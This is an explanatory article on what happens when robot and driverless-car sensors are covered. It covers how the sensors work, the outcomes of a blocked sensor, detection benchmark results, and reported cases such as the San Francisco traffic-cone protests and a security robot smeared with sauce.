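# Covering a robot's sensors: effects on behaviour, difference from vandalism, and defensive response

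## Robot sensors and what it means to obstruct one

Obstructing a robot's sensor means covering or dirtying it so that it receives less information, or wrong information, without being damaged. The cover can be a sticker, tape, paint, cloth or mud. Obstruction can affect any machine that steers by its own sensors, such as driverless cars, sidewalk delivery robots, vehicles that move goods around factories and warehouses, and robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers.

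Suppose a passer-by puts a sticker over one of the cameras on a delivery robot waiting outside a restaurant. The camera keeps taking pictures at the same rate, but every picture now shows the back of the sticker. The motors, brakes and battery are unaffected. Whether the robot then drives on, slows down, stops or calls for help depends on how its software handles those pictures and what its other sensors detect on the same stretch of sidewalk.

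### From sensing to motion

Delivery robots carry many sensors. Starship, which runs delivery robots in eight countries, uses robots that weigh about 38 kg empty, travel at about 4 mph (6.4 km/h) and have twelve cameras, plus radar, ultrasonic sensors and other devices for measuring distance. These sensors all produce numbers, which mean little by themselves. Pärnamaa (2018), a Starship engineer, explains in *How neural networks help delivery robots navigate* that a robot may detect something ten metres away, but its software can hardly make a safe driving decision without knowing what it is.

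The next step, perception, turns the sensor readings into a description of what is around the robot. In the Starship robots of 2018, the central part of this step was an object detection module, a program that takes in camera images and returns a list of boxes, each marking an object such as a car or a pedestrian. Planning then uses that description to choose a path and speed. Starship's rule for obstacles is that the robot slows if an object is beside it and stops if one is in front of it. The motors carry out the planner's decisions.

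Other robots follow much the same order. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, calls the process "Sense, Solve, Go" in *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads*, where "Solve" covers both perception and planning. A student team at the University of Rochester built a small robot with a separate program for each group of sensors. These programs reported obstacles to a central perception program, which determined whether it was safe to move and sent the result to the navigation program.

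The sticker changes only the pixel values. The rest of the software runs as before, but on images that don't show the sidewalk. The detection module may return a list that omits a pedestrian or includes an object that isn't there, and that list is the planner's only source of information about the sidewalk. A gap in the list can also affect other parts of the software, since Pärnamaa counted dozens of components in the Starship software that used the detection module's output.

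Other sensors that observe the same area may partly compensate for a blocked one. Pärnamaa noted that when the detection module disagreed with other sensor readings, the robot asked a human for help, which slowed the delivery. He was writing about unfamiliar objects, such as electric scooters on the sidewalk, but a covered camera could produce the same kind of disagreement if another sensor could still detect what the camera no longer sees.

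Two accidents show how much a robot depends on its sensor data, even when nobody has touched the sensors. In both, a delivery robot drove into a glass bus shelter. The GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* gives the companies' explanations. Serve Robotics chief executive Ali Kashani said that three internal sensors had failed at once in his company's crash, and that the glass was hard to make out in the robot's own video. Coco Robotics attributed its crash, two days later, to muted light on the glass combined with a remote worker's decision to steer through the shelter.

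Many robots can call on remote assistance from a person who sees the robot's data and advises or directs it. When a Serve robot signals for help, according to Caplin News' *'It's kind of adorable'*, the person who answers looks through the robot's cameras and guides it. A sticker over a camera can therefore block part of the helper's view as well as the robot's.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records light from its surroundings. It is the best of these sensors for telling kinds of things apart (a red light from a green one, a person from a post), but distance has to be calculated from the geometry of the image. It needs light and a clean lens. In describing its sixth-generation system, Waymo (2026) says that raindrops, road grime and ice interfere with ordinary car cameras, and the company builds cleaning systems into its own.

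Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and combines many such measurements into a three-dimensional picture. Waymo gives a range of up to 300 metres for the lidar on its older, fifth-generation cars. Lidar works in the dark because it supplies its own light, but that light has to pass out and back through a window, so the window must be clear.

Radar does something similar with radio waves, measuring the distance, speed and direction of objects. It works well in darkness and bad weather. However, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of faults in outward-facing sensors, notes that contaminants on the radome, the protective cover over the antenna, weaken the signal.

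An ultrasonic sensor sends out a pulse of sound too high for people to hear and times the echo to measure the distance to nearby objects. Its face has to be open to the air. The Rochester students mounted two at the front of their robot and gave them the highest priority of all its obstacle sensors.

Robot vacuum cleaners use cliff sensors to avoid falling down stairs. Each sensor shines infrared light at the floor, and if no reflection comes back, the robot treats the spot as a drop, as Omi's *How to calibrate iRobot Roomba cliff sensors* (2024) explains. The light passes through small recessed windows on the robot's underside, which collect dust. Dreame's *How to Clean a Cliff Sensor on a Robot Vacuum* gives their number as four to six, and iRobot's *How do I clean Roomba® cliff sensors?* tells owners to wipe all of them regularly.

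The safety laser scanner of a factory vehicle works on the same principle as lidar, but has the narrower job of sweeping a flat zone around the vehicle for people and objects. If it detects one, the vehicle slows or stops. The scanner is certified for protecting people and must bring the machine to a safe state when it fails. It needs a clear window, although makers design for dirty workplaces. The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) reports that one model, the microScan3 from the sensor company SICK, can still detect nearby objects without false alarms when sawdust sticks to its window. The survey attributes this to the wide scanning angle and the closely spaced pulses, a tenth of a degree apart. Some of those pulses can pass through gaps in the sawdust, so the result is limited evidence of how the scanner would perform behind a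 solid cover.

The effect of a single sticker depends a good deal on which of these sensors a robot has and where they point. If several sensors cover the same space, one can fail without loss of the view, which engineers call redundancy. Waymo's short-range lidars overlap with its cameras, and it relies on lidar and radar where a camera's view is limited. Redundancy costs money. Pärnamaa explained that Starship left lidar out of its robots because customers would not pay for it in the price of a delivery. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026) reports that the Uber Eats robots that arrived in Philadelphia in March 2026 have lidar, cameras and ultrasonic sensors, and cost about $10,000 each.

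### What counts as obstruction

Sensor obstruction differs from other ways of interfering with a robot in three ways. The sensor is intact, the effect ends when the cover comes off, and the robot behaves differently because its software, still working as designed, has worse information.

According to Sunseeker's *Why does the robot perform obstacle avoidance in areas without obstacles?*, a knock can loosen the decorative trim around a robot lawn mower's camera. The trim then slips into the picture, the vision software classifies it as an obstacle, and the mower swerves on an empty lawn. The camera itself still works, and the owner can press the trim back into place or remove it.

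The engineering literature distinguishes damaged sensors from dirty ones in much the same way. Possenti and colleagues classify faults by root cause, so a cracked lens is a hardware fault, while mud, dirt or insects on the protective surface are an environmental fault. Of these, they count only the cracked lens as a fault in the strict sense of ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Dirt on the window falls under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when equipment works but does not perform well enough for the conditions. By that logic, a sticker would be classed with mud. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020), a paper on detecting dirty car cameras, defines soiling as dirt, water or residue on the outer surface of the lens, and says its distinguishing feature is that a cleaning system can undo it.

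The features that distinguish obstruction are not clear-cut. "The effect ends" means that the sensor has a clear view again, but the robot may still need a check or a restart before it returns to work. If the cover leaves glue or scratches, the sensor may not be fully intact.

The criterion about software is hard to apply when a person is driving the robot. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, a 2025 field study, describes two motorised trash barrels that researchers sent around a plaza in New York. Some passers-by deliberately blocked the camera to see how the robot would respond. A hidden researcher was steering the barrels by remote control, so any response came from a person with a poor video picture. The passers-by did cover a sensor, but this is evidence of their curiosity, not of how an autonomous robot reacts.

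Other kinds of interference can also stop or mislead a robot and are easily confused with obstruction. Breaking a sensor causes damage that cleaning can't fix. Kicking a robot over or sitting on it affects its body and may or may not break anything. People in Philadelphia did both to Uber Eats robots in March 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Dazzling and jamming overwhelm a sensor with light or radio energy and leave nothing on its surface to remove. Possenti and colleagues list unintentional versions of both: glare from a low sun, and crosstalk between one car's lidar and another's. Hacking changes the robot's software or data but leaves the sensor's view clear.

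Feeding a robot false signals is harder to distinguish from obstructing its sensors, because both can involve stickers. Researchers at UC Irvine (2025) showed that multicoloured stickers on stop signs and speed limit signs could make a car's sign recognition miss a real sign or register one that did not exist. Because the stickers were on the signs, the camera had a clear view and captured the altered signs accurately, and there was nothing on the car to detect or clean.

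A person can also obstruct a robot without covering its sensors, by standing in its path. *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026), a CNN report, describes Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor who made a habit of standing in front of delivery robots in Philadelphia until police arrested her for it. A robot that stops for a person in its path has detected the person correctly and responded as it should. The traffic-cone protests against driverless cars, reported by KQED, are closer to this case than to covering a lens.

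A single incident can fall into more than one of these categories. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, includes a 2017 incident involving a security robot in San Francisco. People setting up a camp on the robot's route put a tarp over it, knocked it over and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors. The tarp and the sauce were obstruction, but knocking the robot over was not, and anyone who has to judge the incident or repair the robot needs to distinguish between them.

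The definition leaves out intent because the robot's data contain very little evidence of it. *SoildNet* (2019), another paper on dirty car cameras, lists snow, raindrops, fog, mud, grass, oil, dust and sand among the things that spoil the view, and every car meets some of these without anyone putting them there. Mud and brown paint can produce nearly the same image. Another camera may have recorded someone applying the paint, which could matter a great deal to an investigator, but the blocked camera loses the same part of its view either way. Much of the engineering against dirt therefore also helps against deliberate obstruction, up to a point. The cleaning system in *SoildNet* sprays the lens with warm water from its own tank, which should remove mud, but there is no reason to expect it to remove a sticker.

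Three questions remain: how a robot's behaviour changes when one of its sensors is blocked, whether covering a sensor is vandalism if nothing breaks, and what the defender should do. The defender may be the designer or the operator, the organisation that runs the robot and is responsible for it in use. The question about behaviour has to come first, because the answers to the other two depend on whether a covered sensor makes the robot stop at the kerb or lets it continue into a crossing.

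## How a covered sensor changes what a robot does

A robot with a covered sensor may stop, continue in a degraded mode (at lower speed or with fewer tasks), treat the cover as an obstacle, drive on as though the hidden space were empty, or lose track of its position. The outcome depends partly on the cover and partly on how the software interprets the readings. If the software detects the cover, it can stop the robot or switch it to a degraded mode. If the obstruction is undetected, the software continues to treat the readings as valid, and the robot's next move depends on what the bad readings look like.

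Possenti and colleagues use three terms from ISO 26262 that help separate the steps. A fault is an abnormal condition, a term they use broadly enough to include mud on a lidar window. An error is a measured value that differs from the true one, such as a missing reading where a cyclist is standing. A failure occurs when the machine no longer does what its makers intended, for instance when it drives at the cyclist. Mud doesn't have to lead to a failure, because a second sensor may supply the missing reading or the software may detect the error in time to stop the machine.

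### Five outcomes

The simplest response to a covered sensor is to stop. Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, describe a system that lets a helper drive someone's electric wheelchair over the internet. They have so far built it only on a small motorised chassis. In their design, the chair halts and stops accepting the helper's commands if the lidar delivers no fresh data, but the person sitting in it can still use the joystick. A stationary robot won't run into anyone, but it can block a crossing or a warehouse aisle.

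The wheelchair design also has a degraded mode. If one of the less important cameras drops out, the helper gets an alert and can drive only at reduced speed, and the loss of a second sensor stops the chair. The team has specified these responses but not tested them. The design detects a failed lidar by the lack of fresh scans, so it would miss a film that worsened the lidar's view, because the lidar would keep scanning at the normal rate.

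A robot can also stop or turn away because its software mistakes the cover for an obstacle. Farm robots often have this problem, since leaves brush against them as they drive between rows of crops, and a leaf on a lidar produces readings much like those from a wall around the robot. Schreiber, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *An Attentional Recurrent Neural Network for Occlusion-Aware Proactive Anomaly Detection*, used recordings from a small four-wheeled robot with a camera and a lidar, which had driven 4.1 km through fields. They labelled the lidar as covered when the median distance across the central 215 degrees of a scan was below 0.3 metres.

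The team compared programs that predict whether the robot is about to crash or get into other trouble. When they simulated covering both sensors for three frames, about one second, an earlier program predicted a failure although the path was clear. Such a false alarm can interrupt the robot's work. The team's own program keeps a memory of earlier sensor readings, and its predicted probability of failure stayed low at first but rose as the covering went on.

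Relying on memory seems a sensible way to handle a passing leaf, but the evidence is thin. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the new program averaged 0.800 across the whole test set, compared with 0.790 for the earlier one. The results for full covering are just a few illustrated examples. Memory also shows the path as it was before the leaf arrived, so the robot could miss a person who has since stepped onto it.

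Safety engineers worry most about false clear readings, in which the sensor output shows a space as free when something is there. The planning software cannot distinguish an undetected object from an empty sidewalk. Lidar data are especially ambiguous because a blocked pulse may produce no echo, as may a pulse sent into open space. Chandra and colleagues point out that most of a full lidar sweep points at open space, where the absence of an echo is the correct result.

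*Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of BEVFusion, a program that detects objects by combining camera images with lidar data. When the team ran it on lidar alone and removed 90% of the lidar points, it detected nothing in one street scene. Five frames later, it detected an object that had come close enough. At two frames a second, the delay was about two and a half seconds, in which a car at 40 km/h travels about 28 metres. When the team added clean camera images, the program detected the object in the original frame.

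Finally, a covered sensor can make a robot misjudge its position. Many robots locate themselves by matching lidar or camera data to a stored map, and they fill the gaps by counting wheel turns. A cover hides some of the landmarks, so the robot relies more on the wheel count, which gradually becomes less accurate because wheels slip. A smear on a lens stays in the same place in every image while the street moves past, as if the robot were standing still. Good positioning software discards features that disagree with the rest of the view, provided that enough of the view is clear. If the position estimate is off by a metre, a delivery robot may be in the road when its software places it on the sidewalk, even if it detects every obstacle correctly.

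The same cover can therefore be harmless or dangerous. Suppose a delivery robot is waiting at a kerb with a strip of mud across its front lidar. If the software detects the mud, the robot waits and calls for help. If the mud produces very short readings, the software mistakes it for an obstacle, and the robot may wait a long time because the obstacle never moves. If the mud produces no readings and the software takes that for open road, the robot may set off in front of a car, unless a camera or radar facing the same way detects the car.

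### What a cover does to each kind of sensor

Possenti and colleagues list hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, as well as combinations such as a cracked lens that lets in condensation. Dirt on the protective window can cause blind spots or weaken the signal in cameras, lidar and radar. The team released a toolkit of 94 routines (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar) that alter recorded data to imitate these faults, most of them at four levels from mild to extreme. A simulated deposit on a window keeps the same pattern from frame to frame, as real dirt would.

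The toolkit is a good guide to the kinds of distortion to expect, but it can't be used to predict how bad a real smear would be. The team did not calibrate the severity levels against dirty sensors, and its published examples show one frame per sensor. For the dirty lidar window example, the team tried 100 random patterns and chose the one that hid the most distant points.

#### Lidar

An opaque cover over a lidar reflects the laser pulse almost at once. The lidar then reports a very short distance or, if the echo arrives too early for its electronics to accept, no distance. A patch that covers only part of the window hides a wedge that widens with distance. If the patch blocks 10 degrees of the view, the wedge is about 1.7 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres and nearly 9 metres wide at 50 metres, enough to hide a parked van and a person stepping out from behind it.

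A dirty but translucent window shortens a laser sensor's range. If the window lets through a fraction *T* of the light, the echo has *T*² of its normal strength, because the pulse crosses the window twice, going out and coming back. For a surface wider than the laser beam, the strength of the echo falls with the square of the distance, so the maximum range shrinks in proportion to *T*. A window that passes half the light halves the range. Dark objects disappear first because their echoes are already weak. This calculation leaves out scattering by the dirt, which can add false readings close to the sensor.

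Chandra and colleagues measured the effect on a real sensor, a $90 lidar with a range of 8 metres. They made 50 recordings, containing 2,025 scans, in a cluttered indoor space. Some recordings had clear air, others had water mist or dust, and others had a thin film over the lidar's aperture. Most had a test object in front of the lidar, such as a plastic box, a translucent bottle or a crumpled sheet of foil. For each scan, the team calculated what share of the about 43 readings within 30 degrees of straight ahead gave a valid distance.

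That share averaged 76.58% with a clear view, 73.45% in mist, 70.93% in dust and 58.64% with the film. The paper expresses each condition as a percentage of the clear result, which gives 76.6% for the film. The similarity to the clear share of 76.58% is a coincidence. No scan lost the forward view completely.

However, a valid distance reading doesn't necessarily mean that the lidar has detected an object. The team also tried a simple trigger that fired when at least three readings in the forward view were within 1.10 metres. It fired in all 1,878 scans with a test object, but also in all 147 scans without one, because walls and furniture were close enough to set it off. The experiment therefore can't show whether the lidar would have missed a person through the film.

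The size of the drop is also uncertain because the mix of objects and distances differed between conditions. The objects themselves had a large effect. Scans of the foil, averaged over all conditions, gave valid distances only 54.97% of the time, a lower share than scans through the film. The test used one lidar in one room, behind a film that let much of the light through, so the 76.6% can't be assumed to hold for other covers.

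#### Cameras

An opaque cover over the whole lens makes the picture uniformly dark, or nearly so. The effects of partial covers vary more. Anything on the lens is too close to be in focus, so a small spot of mud appears as a blurry dark patch.

*Occluded nuScenes* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) reproduces several of these effects on street images from Boston and Singapore. The simulated dirt adds semi-opaque patches that show up most in bright areas. The simulated water smears the picture in one direction and adds droplets, which lowers the contrast but leaves the general layout of the street visible. An object detector may still find a bus in such a picture but miss a child, because detecting small and distant objects depends on fine detail.

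The effect of an obstruction also depends on the lens. *Learned split-spectrum metalens for obstruction-free broadband imaging in the visible* (2026) compares designs for metalenses, flat lenses that bend light with microscopic structures. When drops of blood were in the way, software that outlines regions in medical images did much worse with the conventional designs, but not with one designed for obstructed views. Such a lens might help with drops and specks, but it can't recover light that a solid cover blocks.

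#### Radar and ultrasonic sensors

Radio waves pass through many materials that stop light, so carmakers can mount radar behind plastic bumpers. Dirt on the radar's cover still weakens the signal, though not necessarily in every direction. In Possenti and colleagues' example, it weakens only the echoes from one sector.

A covering layer reduces a radar's range less than a lidar's. The radar echo from a small object falls with the fourth power of distance, so the maximum range shrinks with the square root of *T*. A layer that passes half the power in each direction (*T* = 0.5) leaves about 71% of the range, compared with half for lidar. This is a reason to point both kinds of sensor at the same space, although the calculation doesn't show how much power a real layer of mud absorbs.

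A cover over an ultrasonic sensor can reflect the sound straight back, which looks like a very close object, or muffle it so that no echo arrives, which looks like free space. If a robot gives its ultrasonic sensors priority, as the Rochester students' robot did, a false echo could stop it even if the other sensors showed a clear path.

#### Cliff sensors

Unlike a typical obstacle sensor, the cliff sensor on a robot vacuum cleaner stops the robot when too little infrared light reflects back. Dark carpet absorbs much of this light, so the robot may treat a black rug as the top of a staircase and stop at its edge.

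Some owners deal with this by taping over the cliff sensors. The tape reflects the sensors' light back, so they always report floor and the robot crosses the rug. This does little harm in a flat without stairs, but in a house with stairs the robot can drive over the edge. The software is unlikely to detect the problem, because a working sensor also reports floor continuously in a room without a drop.

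Dust on the same sensor tends to have the opposite effect. It weakens the reflected light, so solid floor registers as a drop and the robot backs away or stops. The sensor can therefore fail safely or dangerously, depending on what covers it. The owner who uses tape is only trying to get a rug cleaned.

### How much detection suffers

Most measurements of perception loss come from recorded driving data. Researchers take images and lidar scans from a real car, alter them to imitate a covered sensor, and run an object detector on the result. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when the detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer that aren't there.

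*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022), an early comparison, is out of date as a guide to the best software, but it used real dirt. Its researchers sprayed mud onto a transparent film, put the film over a camera lens and photographed a white background. They cut the mud spots out of the photographs and pasted them onto street images. For their BEVFusion tests, Kumar and colleagues took patterns from WoodScape, a collection of images from soiled car cameras, and blurred the affected areas to imitate fog on the lens.

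The two studies also reduced the lidar data in different ways. The 2022 results below use lidar data from only the 120 degrees in front of the car, while the 2025 results use lidar data with 90% of the points removed at random. All the scores are mAP on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings.

| Program and year of test | Sensors used | Clear view | Cameras soiled | Lidar reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
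| DETR3D (2022) | cameras | 34.9 | 14.3 | – |
| MVX-Net (2022) | cameras and lidar | 61.0 | 45.5 | 17.6 |
| TransFusion (2022) | cameras and lidar | 66.9 | 65.5 | 20.3 |
| BEVFusion (2025) | cameras | 35.6 | 20.9 | – |
| BEVFusion (2025) | lidar | 64.7 | – | 34.1 |
| BEVFusion (2025) | cameras and lidar | 68.5 | 65.7 | 50.1 |

When the cameras were soiled, programs that relied on cameras alone lost much of their score. DETR3D lost more than half, and the camera version of BEVFusion lost about two fifths. With a working lidar as well, TransFusion and BEVFusion lost little, but MVX-Net still lost a quarter of its score, so how much a second sensor helps depends on the software.

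Results were worse in the reverse case. With the lidar limited to a third of the circle and the cameras clear in every direction, TransFusion kept only about 30% of its score. When the 2022 researchers removed all the lidar data, all three combined programs they tested scored zero. The programs depended on lidar, so their cameras did not provide useful redundancy.

BEVFusion did better, perhaps because it processes camera images and lidar data separately before merging them. The 2025 test was also gentler in one respect, because removing points at random thins out every object but rarely erases one completely. On lidar alone, BEVFusion's score fell from 64.7 to 56.9 with 60% of the points removed, then more steeply to 48.1 at 80% and 34.1 at 90%. Fog or heavy rain may have roughly this effect. A sticker or a clump of mud removes every point in one direction and leaves the others untouched,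 so the tolerance for 60% random loss doesn't apply to it. The limited-view test from 2022 is the closer comparison for a local cover.

The 2022 paper also reports that a dirty image was worse for the programs than a missing one, but its figures only partly support this. DETR3D scored 14.3 with mud and between 23.9 and 30.0 with one of the six cameras missing, but it scored 3.3 when only the front camera was left. The idea is still plausible, because software can easily recognise and ignore a black picture but may try to interpret the shapes in a smeared one.

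The 2025 camera patterns are also open to question. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found imprecise annotations in WoodScape, as well as data leakage, which is overlap between the data used to train a program and the data used to test it. The leakage matters mostly for programs that learn to recognise dirt from WoodScape. Kumar and colleagues took only the patch shapes from the collection, so imprecise outlines would change which parts of an image they blurred but probably not the broad result.

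Training on damaged data can recover some of the loss. When the 2022 researchers retrained MVX-Net on altered recordings, its average score across the camera faults rose from 44.3 to 49.1. However, its average across the lidar faults fell from 26.4 to 24.6, and its score on clean data fell from 61.0 to 59.4.

These scores measure only detection, so they don't show whether a vehicle would have braked late, swerved or driven normally. A three-point loss could come from missing distant parked cars that don't affect the route, or it could include missing a pedestrian directly ahead.

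A small loss can also be misleading. Possenti and colleagues note that software which compensates for a degraded sensor does not necessarily identify which sensor is degraded. BEVFusion scored 65.7 with soiled cameras, and a vehicle using it might drive much as before, but it would be relying almost entirely on its lidar. People who don't know the cameras are dirty won't know that a patch of mud on the lidar could take away most of the vehicle's remaining ability to detect its surroundings.

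### Covers that let light through

A partly transparent cover can hide things from a recognition program or make it misidentify them. *Adversarial camera stickers* (Li, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) showed that a mostly see-through sticker on a camera lens could make an image classifier report a particular wrong category, which it did about half the time for the chosen objects. In *The Translucent Patch* (2021), Zolfi and colleagues tested a similar cover on object detectors used in driving research. Their patch prevented the detection of about 42% of stop signs, while the detector still found nearly 80% of the other objects. Such an obstruction is particularly hard to notice because the picture looks almost normal and most of the detections are correct. Both teams designed their covers to fool particular recognition software, and a random splash of mud is very unlikely to have such a selective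 effect. The results also apply only to cameras. A lidar facing the same way would still register a solid object where the stop sign stands, although it could not read the sign.

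## Who covers robot sensors, and what has happened

Press reports and field studies describe the people who interfere with robots in the street as protesters with traffic cones, bored students, late-night drinkers and children. Most of them stand in front of robots, sit on them, kick them over or shut them behind barriers, and never cover a sensor. Hardly any of them design a patch to fool the robot's recognition software.

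Motive matters to an operator because it affects how long an incident lasts and whether it will happen again. A curious passer-by usually loses interest within a minute or so, but a protester comes back. Sottile reports that Carolyn Marvin, the retired professor who stood in front of Philadelphia's delivery robots, has said she will do it again.

### The San Francisco traffic cones

In the summer of 2023 an anonymous group, Safe Street Rebel, stopped driverless cars in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Two companies, Waymo and General Motors' Cruise, ran such cars in the city. *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023), an NPR story published by KQED, reports that Waymo had about 100 cars out at any one time, and Cruise had 100 by day and 300 by night. The group put cones on dozens of them over a few months.

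The California Public Utilities Commission, a state regulator, was about to decide whether both companies could carry paying passengers at all hours. A week before the hearing planned for 13 July, the group announced a "Week of Cone" online. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the group argued the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, added to traffic and were a "surveillance nightmare". Activists also urged residents to take part in the hearing.

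Members complained most often about a lack of consent. One, who gave the name "Cone", said in KTVU's *Activists disable SF autonomous vehicles by placing traffic cones on hoods* that a city of 800,000 people had not agreed to be guinea pigs. The group campaigns against cars in general and for public transport, but its organiser said it was not against technology, and many members said they worked in the industry. The cone was partly a joke, and the organiser liked the image of a common traffic cone stopping a car backed by billions of dollars of investment.

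Kerr spent a night out with members of the group and describes their rules in *Anonymous protesters immobilize driverless cars using traffic cones*. They avoided bus routes and would not put a cone on a car with a passenger in it, but any other busy street was acceptable. The first car they ran up to had people inside, so they let it go. The next was an empty Waymo. Someone put a cone on its bonnet, and the car stayed in the middle of the street with its side lights flashing. A car with a cone on it generally waits there until somebody removes the cone.

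These rules protected passengers and buses, but not people driving or cycling behind a stopped car. Cruise raised a similar concern, telling Taylor that obstructing its cars risked congestion for local residents and interfered with its food deliveries and free rides for late-night workers. It also said the cones had little effect on its fleet. Waymo had not commented when Taylor's article appeared.

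Safe Street Rebel replied that the cars caused plenty of trouble without cones, and it had catalogued hundreds of near misses and blunders. The city's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, had separately listed 66 incidents since May 2022, including cars that ran over hoses and blocked fire engines. The commission still approved the expansion, three to one, but the group's videos of stopped cars had spread widely.

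### What the cone does to the car

Many accounts say the protest works by blocking the cars' sensors. According to The Car Guide's *Self-Driving Car Opponents Have a New Weapon* (2023), the cars stop because the cone keeps the roof cameras and lidar from working properly, and Hackaday's *Coning Cars for Fun and Non-Profit* (2023) also describes the cone as being in the way of the sensors. Kerr reported that a cone "confuses the car's sensors", but also that it was unclear why cones disable the cars. Neither company answered NPR's questions about it.

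IFLScience offered another guess about the cause. A safety mechanism may detect something on or in front of the bonnet and keep the car still, for example so that it cannot drive off after hitting a pedestrian.

The first explanation has some basis. Suppose a cone 30 cm wide stands two metres in front of a sensor on the roof. It hides about 9 degrees of the view, or only 2.4% of the full circle. But at a distance of 20 metres, the hidden strip is three metres wide, nearly a whole traffic lane, and it lies straight ahead. A car with no other sensor covering that strip would have good reason to stop. Driverless taxis, however, have other sensors at different heights and positions, and a cone can't block them all.

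Cones also stop these cars without covering anything. A man in Denver repeatedly trapped Waymos by standing cones on the road around them. In *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, Tangermann (2026) explained that the cars treat cones as marking no-go zones, but later in the article repeated the claim that cones work by obstructing the cameras. The first explanation is much better for a cone on the road, since the cameras have to see the cone for the car to obey it.

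Ziwen Wan, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, studied why driverless cars stop or swerve unnecessarily. He told NPR that developers make driving software as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be very serious, so it sometimes fails to drive normally even when the way is safe. Ordinary objects on the road could trigger dangerous behaviour, including abrupt halts and stops in the middle of the road.

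Wan worked with open-source material rather than Cruise's or Waymo's own software, and KQED's account concerns objects on the road, not on the car. His findings make the cautious-software explanation plausible but don't show that this is what happened in San Francisco. A cone on the bonnet would be especially hard for such software to handle because it moves with the car, so the car can't get clear of it by waiting or steering around it.

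On the public evidence, it is more likely that the cars detected the cone correctly and did not move in response, though the companies' logs would presumably settle the matter. Adding another sensor with a view of the same space would help if the cone blocks a sensor, but if the software is reacting to a cone it has detected, more sensors will only detect the cone more reliably.

By contrast, Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, reports that a Waymo drove through San Francisco at about nine in the morning on 10 November 2026 with a parking ticket stuck to its windscreen. This fits both explanations, because paper on the windscreen hides nothing from a sensor on the roof and lies too flat to look much like an obstacle. Waymo may also have changed its software in the three years since the cone protests.

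The ticket shows that a car can keep working with a foreign object on its outer surface. Waymo received 4,178 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2025, about eleven a day, so a car that would not move with paper on its glass could be stranded fairly often. The software would need some way to distinguish a ticket on the glass from one that had slipped over a camera.

### Smeared and painted robots

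The clearest report of soiled sensors on a robot in public concerns a San Francisco security robot that was covered with a tarp and smeared with barbecue sauce in 2017. The San Francisco SPCA, an animal charity, used it to patrol its premises and nearby sidewalks. KTVU's *SF SPCA's robot security scaled back after criticism* describes the robot as five feet tall and 300 pounds, with cameras, laser mapping and licence-plate recognition. The charity credited it with a large fall in burglaries and car break-ins. A large homeless camp also disappeared from the area.

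Fortune's *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry* (2017) connects the anger to gentrification and to the use of a high-tech robot to deter homeless people. The robot cost about $6 an hour to rent in a city with a $14 minimum wage, so it could also look like a replacement for a guard. This background makes a grievance likely, but it isn't a statement from the attackers.

The account comes from the charity's president, Jennifer Scarlett, who said the attack happened within a week of the robot starting work. Her remark, as recorded in the AI Incident Database, is one sentence long and includes nothing about how the robot behaved with sauce on its sensors. The attackers also knocked the robot over, so it may have had little chance to respond.

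Reports about delivery robots are less clear. Wilkins, in *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism*, collects cases from early 2026 and shortly before. In Sheffield, England, someone spray-painted "off our streets" on two robots. A man in Los Angeles photographed a robot that somebody had smeared with faeces. Paint or filth on a robot can easily reach a lens, but Wilkins does not say whether it did in either case. In the other incidents in the article, people kicked or beat robots and, in Leeds, threw one into a bush. None of these involved tape or a sticker over a sensor.

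### Curiosity and play

Avride, which makes the Uber Eats robots in Philadelphia, regards interference as a normal phase when robots arrive somewhere new. In *Uber Eats delivery robot gets kicked in Center City Philadelphia* (Chebanenko, 2026), the company says that people "test" a robot, for example by stepping in front of it, and usually move on within about a minute, while the robot stops and waits. Avride has an interest in playing down interference, and it was responding to a video of somebody kicking one of its robots over. Independent research does support the idea that people test robots out of curiosity.

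In *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (2024), Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues analysed 117 TikTok videos of delivery robots, selected from 612 search results. The most common reaction, with 59 instances, was to slow down or stop and look. Five people went up to the front of the robot or close to its camera to inspect it.

Six people tested a robot by deliberately stepping in front of it, one of them while pretending to tie a shoelace. In eight other instances, people played with a robot. They chased it in five, pretended to kick it in two, and put a drinks can on top of it in one. None of the listed incidents involved covering a sensor. Of 14 robots that could not continue by themselves, passers-by helped 13, and nobody interfered with a robot that was stuck.

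These numbers can't be turned into rates. The team searched for phrases such as "delivery robot" with "lost" or "why", which favours videos of robots in trouble. It also removed videos with staged acts, which probably excluded some pranks. People who film a robot may also behave differently from people who walk past one, so Yu and colleagues counted how many of those involved were filming or knew about the filming. This was true of four of the six people who stepped in front of a robot.

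The team also read 2,067 comments on the videos. In 35 of them (1.7%), the writer expressed an intention to do something reckless, such as kicking the robot over or ramming it with a car. Another 63 expressed affection. Very few of the people who made threats are likely to have gone looking for a robot.

Direct observation avoids the bias towards what people choose to post, and Yu and colleagues summarise several studies that used it. In Aachen, Germany, children often explored a mock-up robot, while some adults resented it. In Utrecht, the Netherlands, most people ignored the robots. In the New York study of motorised trash barrels, passers-by blocked a camera to see what would happen.

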